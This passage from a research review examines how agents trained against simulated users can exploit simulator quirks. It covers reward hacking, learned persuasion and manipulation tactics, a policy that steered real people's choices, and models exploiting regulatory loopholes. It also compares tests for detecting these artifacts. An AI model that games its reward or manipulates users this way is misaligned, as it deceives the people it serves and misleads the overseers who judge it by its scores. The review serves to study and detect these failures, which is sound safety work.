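Zeng and colleagues plot these results as curves and don't list the scores, but the pattern is clear. Someone who looked only at the training reward would have picked the worse agent, and testing it with DeepSeek-V3.2 wouldn't have revealed the mistake. A single test with GPT-4.1 at step 600 would have missed the later fall, so researchers need to repeat such tests throughout training.

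The experiment doesn't identify what the agent exploited, but the researchers suggest that it learned phrasings that draw extra hints or favourable replies from a predictable user. The user's preferences also don't change in this experiment. But a chatbot trained on a simulated user's own ratings can exploit the simulator's quirks more directly, so manipulation tests are probably at greater risk.

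Similar caution applies to the paper's main result. Its best agent succeeded in 79.5% of benchmark tasks, up from 40.7% before training, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and testing. The paper compares the 79.5% with 80.0% for GPT-5, which was tested with GPT-4.1 as the user.

### Simulated users trained on human behaviour

A higher temperature makes a simulated user less predictable, but not necessarily more like a person. In the Meta project *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (October 2026) instead trained a simulated user on human behaviour. They first trained a language model to write the human side of recorded conversations, then trained it on people's reports of why they had sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 behaviours common among real users, such as hiding their criteria, gradually changing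 the request and not answering clarifying questions.

The researchers then froze the simulated user and trained agents with it. Across eight environments, these agents did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, whichever of nine unfamiliar models played the user in the test. This is good evidence that the agents hadn't just learned one program's quirks. It is weaker evidence that the simulated user resembles people, because a more difficult or varied user might help in the same way, as the higher temperature did in the LOGIGEN experiment. Phan and colleagues haven't tested whether the advantage carries over to people.

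The MIMESIS team does compare simulated users with people by measuring how often an agent succeeds at customer service tasks with each. They report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real users, and in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the user. With simulated users built for the purpose, the success rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure. These gaps may be misleading, because the human figure is the same as that of Zhou and colleagues, whose benchmark used a GPT-5.2 agent, according to *OdysSim* (2026). If the MIMESIS team reused that figure, part of the gap comes from the newer agent.

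An assistant can do well with simulated users it did not train with and still do no better with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares copies of a small assistant that differ only in the simulated user they trained with. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person, and another was the same model after further training on messages people had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side for at least five turns, choosing the better reply each time.

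| | Before training | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with user fitted to human messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with the fitted user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Score with a second fitted user, new to every assistant | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant | n/a | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by about 12 points, even with two simulated users that weren't used in training, but people liked it no better than the assistant without this training. The same language models provided both the scores and the training reward, so the assistant may have adapted to those models as well as to the simulated user. People also tested the assistants only on writing, while the simulated conversations covered many topics.

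The swap was still useful for comparing the two trained assistants. Their scores were almost the same with the role-playing user but differed by 9.6 points with the fitted user, and people also preferred the assistant that scored higher with the fitted user. In a separate benchmark, Suh and colleagues found that larger role-playing models didn't produce significantly better assistants, but the largest fitted model did.

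### Can the policy predict its own score?

Another way to look for artifacts is to ask the policy which of two outputs the simulator will score higher. Liu, Mou and colleagues used this diagnostic in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026), a study of language models that learn to exploit loopholes in regulations. Their simulator represents an institution instead of a user. In it, a language model reads a plan, lists its actions, works out their effects and calculates a score under written rules.

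The researchers collected 441 pairs of plans that the policy had written for the same prompt at the same stage of training. Only one plan in each pair had earned points. They showed the policy's language model each pair in both orders, and it picked the successful plan in 53.7% of the 882 trials. Its answers depended mostly on the order. It picked the first plan 66.0% of the time when that plan had succeeded and 58.5% when it had failed.

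Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy was exploiting the regulations rather than the simulator's preferences. The result does count against the explanation that the model predicts what the simulator favours and writes to suit it. But reinforcement learning makes whatever scored well more likely, so a policy can pick up a rewarded habit without being able to identify it. The result also casts doubt on their own explanation, since a model that could identify which plans exploit the regulations should predict that those plans will score well. For the same reason, accurate predictions wouldn't have proved that the policy was exploiting an artifact.

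Better evidence comes from outside the simulator. In 32 settings based on real regulations, the plans included 61% of the loopholes that regulators later closed. A language model matched plans to loopholes, and its matches agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. Some results may still be artifacts of the simulator. In a separate check of 46 cases where the simulator had recorded actions in a plan, both human annotators accepted its reading in only 34.

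For a chatbot trained on a simulated user, researchers could add a simpler check by training a small model to predict the simulated user's ratings from features such as length, layout and stock phrases. In the example at the start of this section, the small model would soon learn that numbered lists predict the ratings.

### Tests from weakest to strongest

Researchers can look for simulator artifacts in six ways, which the table lists roughly in order of strength.

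| Test | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the transcripts | Obvious failures, such as a simulated donor who starts asking for donations | Quirks that look like normal conversation |
| Reword the policy's messages | Reward that depends on exact phrases | Quirks in how the user responds to content |
| Swap the simulated user | Quirks of one model | Quirks that both models share |
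| Use an ensemble of simulated users | Quirks that only some of the models share | Quirks common to language models |
| Compare with recorded human reactions | Quirks common to language models | Reactions to tactics that aren't in the records |
| Run a low-stakes study on people | False alarms and some missed weaknesses | Slow or severe harm |

A researcher can have another language model paraphrase each message before the simulated user sees it. If the reward disappears, the policy was probably relying on particular phrases. The paraphrase has to preserve the tone, though, because removing a compliment would also remove a tactic that works on people.

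Changing how the simulated user talks can expose other kinds of dependence on the simulator. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), agents were trained on users who volunteered all the necessary information, and their success rate fell by about 11 percentage points when 40% masking made the users less forthcoming. Failing to cope with realistic users is a different problem from exploiting a simulator's quirk, but both make results from one simulated user unreliable.

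Measuring the same simulated user in two ways can also help. The persuader in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* earns part of its reward from the belief probes described earlier. When the researchers doubled the weight on these probes, the persuader became better at raising the probe scores than at getting agreement. The scores rose just as far as before, but the share of persuadees who fully agreed fell from 52.5% to 30.0%.

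The same study shows why testing with only one other persuadee isn't enough. The persuader had trained only with Qwen3-14B, which it fully persuaded in 52% of the test scenarios. Its success rate rose to 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna but fell to 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. It beat three untrained persuaders with every persuadee, and its lead over them is more informative than any of the success rates.

Averaging results over an ensemble of simulated users can hide a real danger. If a tactic works on only one simulated user out of five, it may exploit a quirk of that model or a weakness that only a few people share, as with the gameable users in the therapy experiments. Researchers should therefore report results for each simulated user separately and check the exceptions against human data.

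Comparing simulated users with recorded human reactions can reveal quirks that several simulators share. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) compares simulated users of coding agents with the real users they imitate. Two of the simulators, including the paper's own, more often asked for extra work that the real user had never requested, such as repeating checks. An agent could please them by offering work that the real user didn't want. In *OdysSim*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to simulate people matched recorded human reactions more closely than any other simulator tested. Some leading models heavily trained as assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were among the weakest at matching human behaviour.

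The tests that use only simulated users mostly catch false alarms, because they start with a policy that has already learned a tactic and check whether the tactic depends on one simulator. If the simulated user it trained on lacked a human weakness, the policy never learned to exploit that weakness, so testing it on a more vulnerable user may still find nothing. The researcher would have to train a new policy on the more vulnerable user, and would need human data to know whether people share the vulnerability.

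### Policies tried on people

According to *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), the ultimate test of a simulated user is whether agents trained on it do better with real people. The paper explains that this is hard to check because many benchmark tasks, such as asking to exchange shoes and then deciding on a refund, are so specific that participants would have to follow an artificial script. Its study instead used suggestion cards that a language model updated during the conversation.

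"Human evaluation" of a persuader often doesn't test whether it persuades real people. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026), two annotators rated how persuasive and realistic the conversations were, but GPT-4o played the persuadee. El and Zou did test how much their sales pitches appealed to real people, but the other persuaders described earlier that practised on simulated people had no such test.

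A policy can work with people even when its simulated user sounds very different from them. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) tested an agent that finds objects and asks its user for clarification. The agent succeeded in 29 of 50 tasks with a simulated user and 27 of 50 with a real one, although the simulated replies averaged 30.2 words and the real ones averaged 4.3. The test was too small to rule out a gap of 10 or 15 percentage points in success rate.

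The best evidence that a policy can learn to exploit people by training on a simulation comes from *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020). Participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. After each choice they saw either a smiley face, which counted as a reward, or a sad face. Before each choice, a hidden policy decided which squares would give a reward. Its goal was to make people choose one particular square as often as possible, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square.

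The researchers fitted a small neural network to the choices of 484 people who had done the task without this policy, then trained the policy against the network. The policy learned to put rewards on the target square when the simulated person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them. The simulated people chose the target 76.4% of the time. When 157 new people did the task with the policy, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had no preference, so about three quarters of the effect carried over from the simulated people to real ones.

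Dezfouli and colleagues also tested the method on an algorithm whose behaviour they knew exactly. The policy achieved its target 73.8% of the time against a network fitted to the algorithm and 73.4% against the algorithm itself, so in that case the fitted network introduced almost no error. The larger drop with people may come from flaws in the model of human choice or from differences between the two groups of participants.

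This policy exploited how people learn from rewards, not just a quirk of the network. But the simulated and real people did the same task, with only two possible responses, so a similar result for conversations is far from certain. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) studies the same kind of manipulation with much smaller networks of four hidden units, which are easier to inspect, and proposes an audit to detect it.

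A human study that tests only what the policy learned can miss human weaknesses that the simulated user lacks. To look for these, researchers could write their own flattering or one-sided messages on harmless topics and show them to both real people and the simulated user. If the messages influenced people much more than the simulated user, a policy trained on that user could appear safe only because the user is less susceptible to such messages.
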